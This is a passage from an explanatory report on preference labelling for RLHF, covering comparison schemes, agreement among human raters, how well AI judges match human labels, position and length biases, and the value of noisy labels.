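| Each answer scored separately | 16 | 8.2 million |
| Comparisons in a circle | 16 | 8.2 million |
| Comparisons with a pivot, both orders | 30 | 15.4 million |
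| All pairs, one order | 120 | 61 million |
| All pairs, both orders | 240 | 123 million |

Human raters would therefore need something like the circle to finish in 230 days, since comparing all pairs once would take them almost five years. Some developers do compare all pairs when the judge is a machine. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a later NVIDIA model, reports doing so to get a better training signal.

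### Turning a few human labels into millions of scores

A reward model can supply the labels a training run needs beyond those people can provide. Arena uses one trained on millions of visitors' votes for its rankings. It can rank a new AI model in under an hour, while ranking by human votes takes days.

Others collect no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training recipe from Amazon with 4,096 to 8,192 answers per step. Every stage uses existing public data, and in the last stage an AI judge supplies the preference scores. Human choices may still influence such a judge through its own training, but Amazon didn't have to wait for raters.

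In May 2025, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA considered judges that write out their reasoning much less practical for RLHF because of the computation they need. By December, *Nemotron 3 Nano* had reported an RLHF run that used such a judge, a model with 235 billion parameters. NVIDIA had trained it on the HelpSteer3 labels, a selection of Arena votes and some synthetic safety data. At each step, the judge made 16 comparisons for each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 in total. In 20 steps it made more comparisons than there are labelled pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, which thousands of raters took up to seven months to produce.

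## How often human raters agree with one another

Two raters who compare the same pair of answers usually pick the same one between 60% and 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

### How to measure agreement

The agreement rate includes matches that happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for these:

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the agreement rate, and E is the rate expected if each rater chose each option as often as before but ignored the answers' content. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. By chance, both would pick left on 25% of pairs and right on another 25%, so E is 0.5 and kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.46.

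Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which here gives 1 − 0.27/0.5 = 0.46 again. It can handle any number of raters, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are bigger than others. Two relatives of Cohen's kappa are also common. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two raters, and weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. All of these coefficients are 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

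Agreement statistics become hard to interpret when nearly every label is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. But the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. With only one rejection, the sample couldn't show whether the two would reject the same bad pairs. Preference labels largely avoid this problem if the answers appear in random order, because each side then wins about half the time.

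Agreement coefficients can also differ widely for the same ratings. Reviewers in *Asking the Right Questions* (2025), a study of templates for medical consultations, gave identical ratings 86.9% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.612, while Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.904.

### Agreement with whom?

Published rates may compare a rater with another rater, with the majority, or with the researchers running the project. These numbers are not interchangeable.

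Suppose three people label each pair of responses, and any two of them agree 73% of the time. All three then agree on 59.5% of response pairs and split two to one on the other 40.5%, because two of the three raters still agree with each other in a split (0.595 + 0.405/3 = 0.73). An average rater matches the majority on 86.5% of response pairs (0.595 + 0.405 × 2/3). This is 13.5 points higher than the agreement between two raters on the same labels, partly because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority.

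Agreement with the researchers measures whether raters apply the standard the developer intended. Raters who all misread the instructions in the same way could agree perfectly with one another and still disagree with the researchers.

### The figures from 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that raters comparing summaries of Reddit posts agreed with one another 72% of the time in the training data. The raters had completed paid training, and the researchers kept only raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. On a subset that the researchers had also labelled heavily, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). These rates leave out comparisons with the researchers in which either person was indifferent, which makes agreement look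 higher than it would with ties included.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and screened them partly on their ability to recognise harmful answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that these raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. A second group, whom OpenAI did not screen and whose labels it did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have judged different pairs, so the gap doesn't show that screening lowers agreement, but screening clearly wasn't necessary for high agreement.

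The often-quoted 63% from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) is the rate of agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, not among crowdworkers. Anthropic chose its workers by spot-checking their writing instead of their labels, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. The comparison covered about 320 pairs, which the researchers suspected were unusually hard because their reward model also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set. The 63% is therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's 73%, since the people compared, the instructions and the sample all differed.

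### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate can give an estimate of how often raters are right, if each pair has a correct answer. Suppose every rater picks it with probability p, and their errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = p² + (1 − p)²

The solution for p above one half is p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. For A = 0.73, the square root of 0.46 is about 0.68, so p is about 0.84. When the labels are balanced, 2A − 1 also equals kappa.

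| Agreement rate | Kappa (balanced labels) | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 63% | 0.26 | 75% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 84% |
| 77% | 0.54 | 87% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 95% |

In the summary data, individual raters agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. These figures allow a rough test of whether errors are independent. If raters and researchers were all equally accurate and made independent errors, 72% agreement would imply that each was right 83% of the time. The majority of three would then be right 92% of the time and agree with a researcher on 78% of pairs, close to the observed 77%. If raters had instead agreed on all the easy pairs and guessed on the rest, the majority would have agreed with researchers no more often than a single rater.

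The estimate is too high when pairs vary in difficulty. If raters are always right on half the pairs and guess on the other half, they agree on 75% of pairs and are right on 75%, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85%. The estimate is also too high when raters make the same mistakes. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, and two raters misled by such a link agree on the wrong answer. Raters can also differ in accuracy. One with 95% accuracy and one with 76% would still agree about 73% of the time. If the choice is a matter of taste, p is only the share of raters who prefer the more popular answer.

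### Narrower questions get more agreement

Recent studies cover tasks ranging from checking a single requirement to judging emotional support. In *MKA* (2026), people mark professional work as passing or failing specific criteria. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), they compare two lines of reasoning under a four-part protocol that allows ties. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compare finished work from their own occupation. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers long research reports, and *AttuneBench* (2026) covers replies in emotional conversations.

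| Task | Raters and items | Agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on one criterion | 3 raters per criterion | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| Reasoning, four-part protocol | 3 raters, 100 items | 70% unanimous | 0.71 |
| Research reports | 3 of 16 experts, 5,651 pairs | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Professional work | Experts, 220 tasks | 71% | 0.42 if balanced |
| Emotional conversations | 3 raters | 49–63% | −0.02 to 0.23 |

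Experts comparing professional work agreed no more than raters comparing Reddit summaries, although each comparison took the experts more than an hour. Among the research reports, agreement also varied by subject, with a coefficient of 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

These studies differ in many ways besides the question raters were asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) provides a cleaner comparison. Its crowdworkers gave either one overall preference or separate preferences for helpfulness and safety. They agreed 61.7% of the time on the overall preference, 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. To give an overall preference, each rater had to decide how much risk a more helpful answer was worth. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately removes that source of disagreement from the labels, but the developer must then decide how to weigh them.

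### How filtering raises the published figure

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 labels have a weighted kappa of 0.890, far above any figure in the table for open-ended comparisons. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. Filtering alone can produce high agreement, even from random votes. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three votes will always match, so keeping the three that agree best gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker with NVIDIA's six-point scale and three to five raters, but the selection still raises the coefficient.

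In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the previous dataset in the series, weighted kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality checks and the same selection of three raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restored the labels that NVIDIA had removed and turned the scores into preferences by subtracting one answer's score from the other's, which gave a weighted kappa of 0.389. For MultiPref, another dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, it was 0.268.

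A high agreement coefficient calculated after filtering describes only the labels the developer kept, so it doesn't predict how often two new raters would agree on a new pair.

### Better models make the choice harder

Meta's raters for Llama 2 marked how much better the chosen answer was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". As the model improved over the 14 weekly batches, the share in the lowest category rose steeply and the share marked "significantly better" fell.

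Raters agree less often when two answers are close in quality, even if they judge just as carefully. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 2 means that each rater picks the better answer with probability 0.88, so two raters agree 79% of the time. They agree 61% of the time at a gap of 1 and 53% at a gap of 0.5. Meta saw the same pattern when three people judged each comparison between finished models. Agreement, measured with a version of Gwet's chance-corrected coefficient for rating scales, was near 0.55 when one model was clearly stronger and near 0.37 when the two were closely matched.

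The effect matters especially for online reinforcement learning, which compares several answers from one policy. In the summary project, researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy after reinforcement learning.

Published agreement rates haven't fallen steadily since 2020, and the 71% for professional work in 2025 is close to the 73% for Reddit summaries. Developers have also changed the tasks, the raters and the pairs they select, so these figures can't isolate the effect of better models on agreement.

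### Error, taste or no settled preference

Developers can reduce disagreement caused by mistakes, but they may want to preserve disagreement caused by different values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the first kind noise, which comes from inattention, unclear instructions and similar errors, and the second signal, which comes from raters' beliefs and experience. Disagreement may also arise when raters have no settled preference and answer only because the form requires it.

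An agreement rate can't distinguish between these explanations. A rate of 73% fits raters who each make a mistake on 16% of pairs, but it also fits a population in which 84% firmly prefer one answer and 16% firmly prefer the other. The expected benefit from a majority vote is also the same in both cases.

Some evidence suggests that raters disagree because of error. After discussing their comparisons, the OpenAI researchers agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that they had often missed something at first. But people also give way to one another in discussion, so the 95% may partly reflect conformity. Skimming doesn't seem to be the main cause of disagreement, at least in the reading data from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), where raters who read less of an answer didn't disagree more. Re-reading was associated with agreement, and long, looping paths through the text with disagreement,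 perhaps because raters go back and forth more on hard pairs.

Zhang and colleagues argue that disagreement between raters often reflects differences in taste. Raters split over which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers then sorted samples of these pairs by likely cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was a factor in about 40% of them. One pair contained a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer on whether gold or silver makes a better gift. Factual or other errors were a factor in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. The researchers judged the causes themselves, and when three of them classified the same examples, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

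### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

Experts can disagree because they hold different professional standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI answers to invented mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with a shared rubric, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

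Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. Raters disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on ADHD.

Agreement was lowest on whether an answer made the AI's limits clear, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2 on this factor, and explained in an interview that a high score required the AI to say outright that it was not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Because each applied a clear but different rule, the average of their scores matches neither rule.

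These coefficients probably exaggerate how much the three psychiatrists would disagree on preference labels. The intraclass correlation counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement, but a strict rater and a lenient one can still rank two answers in the same order. Part of the dispute over the AI's limits could also disappear if the rubric stated which rule to use. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible clinical view. The study can't show how common each view is, because it had only three raters, all trained in the United States. It also can't show how much of the disagreement came from each rater's own inconsistency, because they scored every answer only once.

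### When raters disagree with themselves

Asking the same person again helps to separate the explanations. A rater with a firm preference should give the same answer, while one who guessed or had no opinion often won't. But a rater who misunderstands the instructions the same way each time also looks consistent.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't reflect real preferences. They looked for repeated exchanges in PRISM, the dataset that supplied the question about South Africa's president, and found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no underlying preference. They selected these cases for being inconsistent,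 so the count doesn't show how common the problem is. Their estimates of how often scores for very similar exchanges differ by at least 15 points range from 20% to 55%, depending on which exchanges they count.

In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, removing the less consistent raters reportedly flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. If inconsistency were only random error, removing the less consistent raters should not have shifted the average in one direction.

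The result depends on the measure of inconsistency, which compares the spread of each rater's scores within a topic, such as self-harm, with the spread across random sets of that rater's prompts. A rater who scores every self-harm prompt near 100 counts as consistent, while one who carefully separates requests for help from requests for instructions may count as inconsistent. The measure may therefore partly favor raters who judge by topic, which could also explain why "consistent" raters were stricter.

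The 18.6% may also be too high. In the detailed simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Using only the consistent half of raters flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half flipped it on 11. If the 18.6% is the sum of both sets of flips, removing inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on only about 11% of prompts. Removing half the raters at random would probably flip some borderline verdicts too, and that comparison is needed to show how much inconsistency contributes.

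Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is often easier than rating harm, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

### The case for keeping disagreement in the data

A majority vote gives a narrow split and a unanimous choice the same label. In the summary project, seven workers compared two summaries of a post by an anxious bride. Four chose a summary that covered the main point but contained an inaccuracy, and three chose one that was accurate but missed the point. If a reward model is trained on only the majority label, its loss on this pair keeps falling as it scores the first summary further above the second. If it is trained on all seven labels, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is ln(4/3), or about 0.29. That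 gap gives the first summary a 57% chance of winning, which matches the share of workers who chose it.

Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches on MultiPref. On pairs that most raters called a tie, a reward model trained on majority labels gave the higher-scoring answer an average 66% chance of being preferred, compared with 58% for a model trained on every label. But when raters disagreed about which answer was better, even the model trained on every label favoured one answer about as strongly as when raters agreed. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, and it was much better at distinguishing pairs where raters disagreed from pairs where they agreed.

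Labels from people with no opinion are harder to defend, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding them or giving them less weight. But filtering can also discard useful information. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that most attempts to filter labels made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better than no labels, and excluding workers with poor agreement didn't help.

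If a developer stores every label with an anonymous code for the rater, it can take a majority vote or drop unreliable raters later, but it can't recover the individual votes if it stores only the majority label. Checking a rater's consistency costs little. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. Collecting several opinions on every pair costs far more, so the OpenAI team usually bought one label per pair and measured agreement on a shared pool that made up 10% to 20% of each rater's work.

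## How often AI judges agree with humans and with themselves

Capable AI judges choose the same answer as a human rater on roughly 65% to 80% of pairs. Two people usually agree on 60% to 80%, so developers often treat an AI judge as a fair replacement for a rater. But many published comparisons test the judge on easier pairs than the people had, or measure the judge and the people against different standards.

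### Three sizes of PaLM 2

In their 2023 experiment, which priced an AI label at $0.06, Lee and colleagues also measured how often PaLM 2 chose the same answer as the human rater. They used 3,000 to 4,000 labelled pairs for each of three tasks. On Reddit summaries, the largest version of the model agreed with the rater on 78.0% of pairs, a smaller one on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%.

Lee and colleagues compared the judge's 78% agreement with human raters to the 73% to 77% agreement among people in OpenAI's summary project, and concluded that the judge performed well. But they kept only the summary pairs on which the rater had been highly confident, while OpenAI's figures include close calls. Two people would also agree more often on the easier pairs, so the judge may still have been worse than a person. The other two tasks had no such filter, and the best prompts reached only 69.1% agreement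 on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness.

The prompt affected agreement less than the size of the model did. Asking which summary was better gave 76.1% agreement. Adding detailed instructions and asking the model to reason first raised this to 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement to 69.8%, although two examples raised agreement on harmlessness. With about 3,500 pairs, the margin of error is around 1.4 percentage points, so some of the smaller differences between prompts may be due to chance.

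### The order of the answers

Lee and colleagues tested judge models of three sizes, showing them each pair of summaries in both orders. The largest model's choice changed with the order on 18% of pairs, compared with 21% for the middle model and 56% for the smallest. When its choice changed, the largest model had nearly always picked the summary shown first, while the other two had nearly always picked the one shown second.

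A judge that picks the same position when the order is swapped chooses each summary once, so a single call matches the human label half the time on those pairs. The smallest model did this on 56% of pairs, so its single calls could agree with the rater on at most 72% of all pairs (0.44 + 0.56/2), even if it matched the rater on every other pair. The limit for the largest model is 91%.

Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of the two responses. This cancels a constant bias towards one position, but if the judge has no preference between the responses, the average won't show one either.

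### Scoring answers separately

Another way to avoid order effects is to have the judge score each answer separately and then compare the scores. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and direct comparison with ten models, on 1,000 pairs from each of the three datasets that Lee and colleagues used. The table shows agreement with human labels for four of the models, with separate scoring first and direct comparison second.

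| Judge | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.3% / 72.8% | 74.3% / 68.1% | 81.6% / 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | 76.1% / 72.9% | 73.8% / 73.7% | 79.1% / 55.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 75.0% / 71.4% | 73.3% / 71.2% | 73.9% / 67.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 67.3% / 65.7% | 72.1% / 66.4% | 61.9% / 61.4% |

Separate scoring did better in every case. On harmlessness, GPT-4's agreement on the same pairs fell from 79% to 56% when the prompt changed, so an agreement rate depends on the prompt as well as the judge.

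The table probably exaggerates the advantage of separate scoring. For direct comparison, He and colleagues averaged the agreement rates from the two orders instead of combining the two judgements into one label. A pair therefore counts as half right if the judge's choice changed with the order. Scores from 1 to 10 also produce ties, and leaving ties out would raise the agreement rate.

### Why a judge can match the majority better than a person does

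*AlpacaEval* measures how well one person matches the rest by comparing each of the four crowdworker labels on a pair with the majority of the other three. It compares the AI judges' labels with the same three-person majorities.

| Judge | Agreement with majority | Bias | Variance | Chooses longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 28.4 | 14.6 | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% | 32.3 | 8.2 | 79% |
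| One person | 65.7% | 0 | 34.3 | 64% |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2% | 37.8 | 0 | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 39.4 | 34.1 | 59% |

GPT-4 matched the majority more often than a person did, but it could have done so without being better at recognising good answers. Suppose that in every pair, 74% of people prefer the same answer. A majority of three people then picks that answer 83% of the time, and a fourth person matches the majority about 66% of the time, as in the AlpacaEval data (0.74 × 0.83 + 0.26 × 0.17). A judge that always picked the more popular answer would match the majority 83% of the time, because it would be predicting what most people like, while each person votes for their own preference. In this example, GPT-4's 69.2% agreement corresponds to picking the more popular answer in about 79% of pairs.

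### What the bias and variance columns measure

The developers measured variance by collecting four labels per pair from each judge and counting how often one label differed from the majority of the other three. They measured bias by counting how often the judge's most common label differed from the most common human label.

The human variance of 34.3 is 100 minus the agreement rate of 65.7. It measures disagreement between different people, so it includes differences in taste, while GPT-4's 14.6 measures its disagreement with itself. The two figures therefore don't show that a person changes their mind more often than GPT-4 does.

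The human bias is 0 by definition, because the calculation compares the human majority with itself. In the example above, two separate groups of four people would favour different answers on about 28% of pairs (2 × 0.83 × 0.17), and on more if some pairs were harder than others. GPT-4's bias of 28.4 is therefore about what another small group of crowdworkers would get. The developers warn that the column probably overstates the judges' real bias.

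Asking GPT-4 the same question repeatedly would improve its agreement with humans only slightly. Its most common label matched the human majority on 71.6% of pairs, about two points more than a single label did.

### Do people have the same bias towards length?

A rule that always picks the longer answer is free and always gives the same label to the same pair. It matches the human majority on 62.2% of pairs, only 3.5 points less than a person does. AlpacaEval suggests, based on this agreement, that the bias towards length may come from people. When one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, people chose the longer one 64% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 68% of the time.

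This is a reasonable defence of AI judges if the goal is to predict human preferences. Some of the preference for longer answers may not be a bias, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user wanted. But judges can exaggerate this preference. Llama 3 70B chose the longer answer 79% of the time, even though it matched the majority slightly more often than a person did.

AlpacaEval's rankings of chat models also suggest that its judge overvalued length. Correcting the judge's results for length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's ranking by human votes from 0.93 to 0.98. If the judge and the voters had valued length equally, the correction should not have brought the two rankings closer.

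### Agreement since GPT-4

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) reported that GPT-4's judgments matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. The researchers had first tried to reduce known biases in AI judges, including favouring the first answer, longer answers and the judge's own answers. They warned that GPT-4 still made mistakes when grading mathematics and reasoning.

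More recent studies cover a wider range of tasks. *GDPval* uses an automated grader to compare finished professional work. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) has judges decide whether two database entries refer to the same thing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares a judge's ranking of answers with people's preferences, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) has people and models rate the stance a text takes.

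| Task | Judge | Judge and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work | Grader built on GPT-5 | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Matching entries | Claude Opus 4.7 | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.90 |
| Preferred answers, ties excluded | AI judge | 72% | – |
| Stance of a text | Panel of three models | correlation 0.85 | correlation 0.77 |

Agreement is highest for matching entries, which have a correct answer. The 72% for preferred answers comes from only 57 comparisons, because people called another 39 a tie, and its margin of error is more than ten points. When rating stance, two individual models correlated at 0.79, about the same as two people, at 0.77. The panel's 0.85 can't be compared directly with these figures, because it compares the median of three models with the median of three people, and medians smooth out individual differences.

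The five-point gap on GDPval's expert work understates the difference. A win for the AI's work counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. OpenAI also left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't judge them reliably, for example when they required internet access.

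The grader agreed less with experts on work by the more capable OpenAI models. OpenAI points to evidence that models often favour their own answers. This bias would be a problem for a developer whose judge and policy come from the same model family. But experts also agreed less with one another on work by stronger models, so the bias may not explain the whole drop.

### Which people, and on which items?

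In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three sets of human ratings from software engineering, covering summaries of code, notes explaining changes to code, and readability. They compared each human rater with the median of the other human raters, and each AI judge with the median of all the human raters. Overall, the best AI judges from the original studies did worse than a human rater. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those judges, though even newer models might be.

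The AI judges appeared to do better than people on some of the items that people disagreed about most. A study by He and colleagues shows that the way researchers select these items can create this apparent advantage. An item counts as disputed when its human raters gave different scores, so those raters necessarily agree poorly with one another. The judge's score plays no part in the selection. When the team put a person in the judge's place, that person had the same apparent advantage in judging the content of code summaries.

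Results also depend on which people provide the labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had scored the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average scores were reliable, so they weren't scoring at random. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did, so the two groups seem to have valued different things. Making the judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap.

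### Judges and the votes of real users

Votes on public websites can also be used to test whether AI judges prefer the same answers as people. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked the answers to each question by votes, divided them into four levels, and asked AI judges to rank answers from different levels.

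The average correlation (0 means no relationship) between the judges' rankings and the users' votes ranged from −0.127 for ChatGPT to 0.182 for Claude. The judges picked the most popular answer 8% to 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

To find out why, the researchers asked models to write answers aimed at each level of popularity. The models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation when aiming for higher popularity. Among real answers, the more popular ones tended to have emotional appeal and memorable wording, while explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. A program trained to predict the intended popularity of AI-written answers had a correlation of 0.947 on those answers but −0.073 on real ones.

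However, votes differ from preference labels because they also depend on how many people see an answer. Zhang and colleagues treat them as a measure of engagement, not of underlying preference. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in traffic between questions, but an early answer can still collect more votes than a better one posted later.

When 100 people compared AI-written answers directly with real ones, they preferred the AI-written answer 60% of the time, though they usually thought the real one seemed more human. A judge that predicts votes badly may therefore still predict direct comparisons fairly well.

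### Repeatable and popular, but wrong

Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same label when asked again. A test of it has to show the answers in both orders, because a judge that always picks the first answer would look perfectly repeatable if the order never changed.

An AI judge can rate consistently and still disagree with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) examines this with two locally run judges and 300 answers that nine people also rated. The average correlation between pairs of human raters was 0.967, so disagreement among them can explain little of any large gap between their ratings and a judge's.

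A judge can also be repeatable and agree with people but still be wrong. Suppose a user asks for a study on sleep and memory. One answer gives three invented links. The other admits that it can't name a specific study and suggests search terms. A judge that can't open links picks the answer with links ten times out of ten, regardless of the order in which the answers appear. Nine out of ten raters, who don't check the links either, pick it too. Repeatability is 100% and agreement is 90%, but the label is wrong because the user needed a real study.

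Asking the judge again or hiring more raters who don't open links would only confirm the mistake. A short program that tests each link would catch it. Anthropic's crowdworkers made this mistake too.

### The alternative annotator test

An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a judge is good enough to replace a rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test to decide this:

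1. At least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher checks how many of the remaining people gave the same label as the judge, and how many gave the same label as the person set aside.
3. The judge's score is the share of items on which it matched the remaining people at least as well as the person did. The person's score is calculated in the same way, and ties count for both.
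4. The researcher subtracts an allowance, called ε, from the person's score, because human labels cost more. A t-test then checks whether the judge's score is significantly higher than the reduced score.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. Suppose that on 100 items, an expert matches the other experts better than the judge does on 20, the judge does better on 15, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge scores 0.80 and the expert 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to beat 0.65, and its lead of about 2.5 standard errors is enough to win. It would not win with an allowance of 0.1, because its lead over the new threshold of 0.75 is less than one standard error.

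The judge can therefore pass even though the expert did slightly better. Given the savings, passing justifies using this judge, with this prompt, instead of another rater of the same kind on similar items. It doesn't show that the judge is better than people or that its labels are correct.

The allowance also strongly affects the result. Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A developer should therefore choose the allowance before seeing the results.

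At the suggested allowances, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference labelling, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of these comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 66%. These figures don't show that GPT-4o performs at human level, because a single expert also matches the majority more often than they match another expert.

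A model can also pass by giving the most common label. People gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the source text. The small model Mistral 7B also gave mostly top scores and passed on that question, but across all the questions about summaries, the correlation between its scores and people's was only 0.12.

Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets the highest possible score if it always gives the raters' majority label, even when the majority is wrong. The judge that favoured invented links could therefore pass if the raters made the same mistake. This is why they recommend expert raters where possible. If only one expert is available, they suggest treating that expert's labels as correct and testing whether the judge matches them better than non-experts do.

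## What disagreement does to the value of a label

A wrong label does more harm than a missing one because it takes a correct label to cancel it. If the errors are random, a developer can make up for them by collecting more labels, and a simple formula gives the number needed. If the errors recur on the same kind of answer, more labels reinforce the reward model's mistake.

### How much a noisy label is worth

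Suppose each label names the wrong answer with probability e, independently of the others. Then n labels carry roughly as much information as a smaller number of error-free ones:

clean-equivalent labels = n × (1 − 2e)²

At e = 0.16, about 16 of every 100 labels are wrong. They cancel 16 of the 84 right ones, which leaves a signal of 68 instead of 100, while the random scatter stays about the same. The signal grows in proportion to the number of labels, but the scatter grows only with the square root of that number. Making up the loss therefore takes 1/0.68², or about 2.2, times as many labels, so each noisy label is worth about 0.46 of a clean one.

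The formula follows from a result that Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove in *Provably Robust DPO*. Under simplifying assumptions about the policy, the policy's error is at most proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters being fitted. Dividing n by (1 − 2e)² cancels the factor of 1/(1 − 2e) that the noise adds.

To get this guarantee, they change the loss so that the noise cancels on average:

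corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the label as given − e × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

In the example about South Africa's president, the loss was 0.13 for a label favouring GPT-4's answer and 2.13 for the opposite label. With e = 0.16, the corrected losses are −0.34 and 2.60. If 84% of labels favour GPT-4's answer and 16% favour the other, the corrected losses average 0.13, the same as the loss for a clean label. The correction doesn't remove the scatter, so the developer still needs more labels. It also requires knowing e, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest finding by trying several values on held-out data.

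A developer can estimate a label's worth from agreement alone. If two raters are equally accurate and make independent errors, (1 − 2e)² equals 2A − 1, where A is their agreement rate. Dividing a label's price by 2A − 1 gives the cost of one clean-equivalent label. The table uses the crowdworker and programmer prices from earlier and assumes that programmers agree as often as the professionals in *GDPval*.

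| Raters | Price per label | Agreement | Worth in clean labels | Cost per clean-equivalent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
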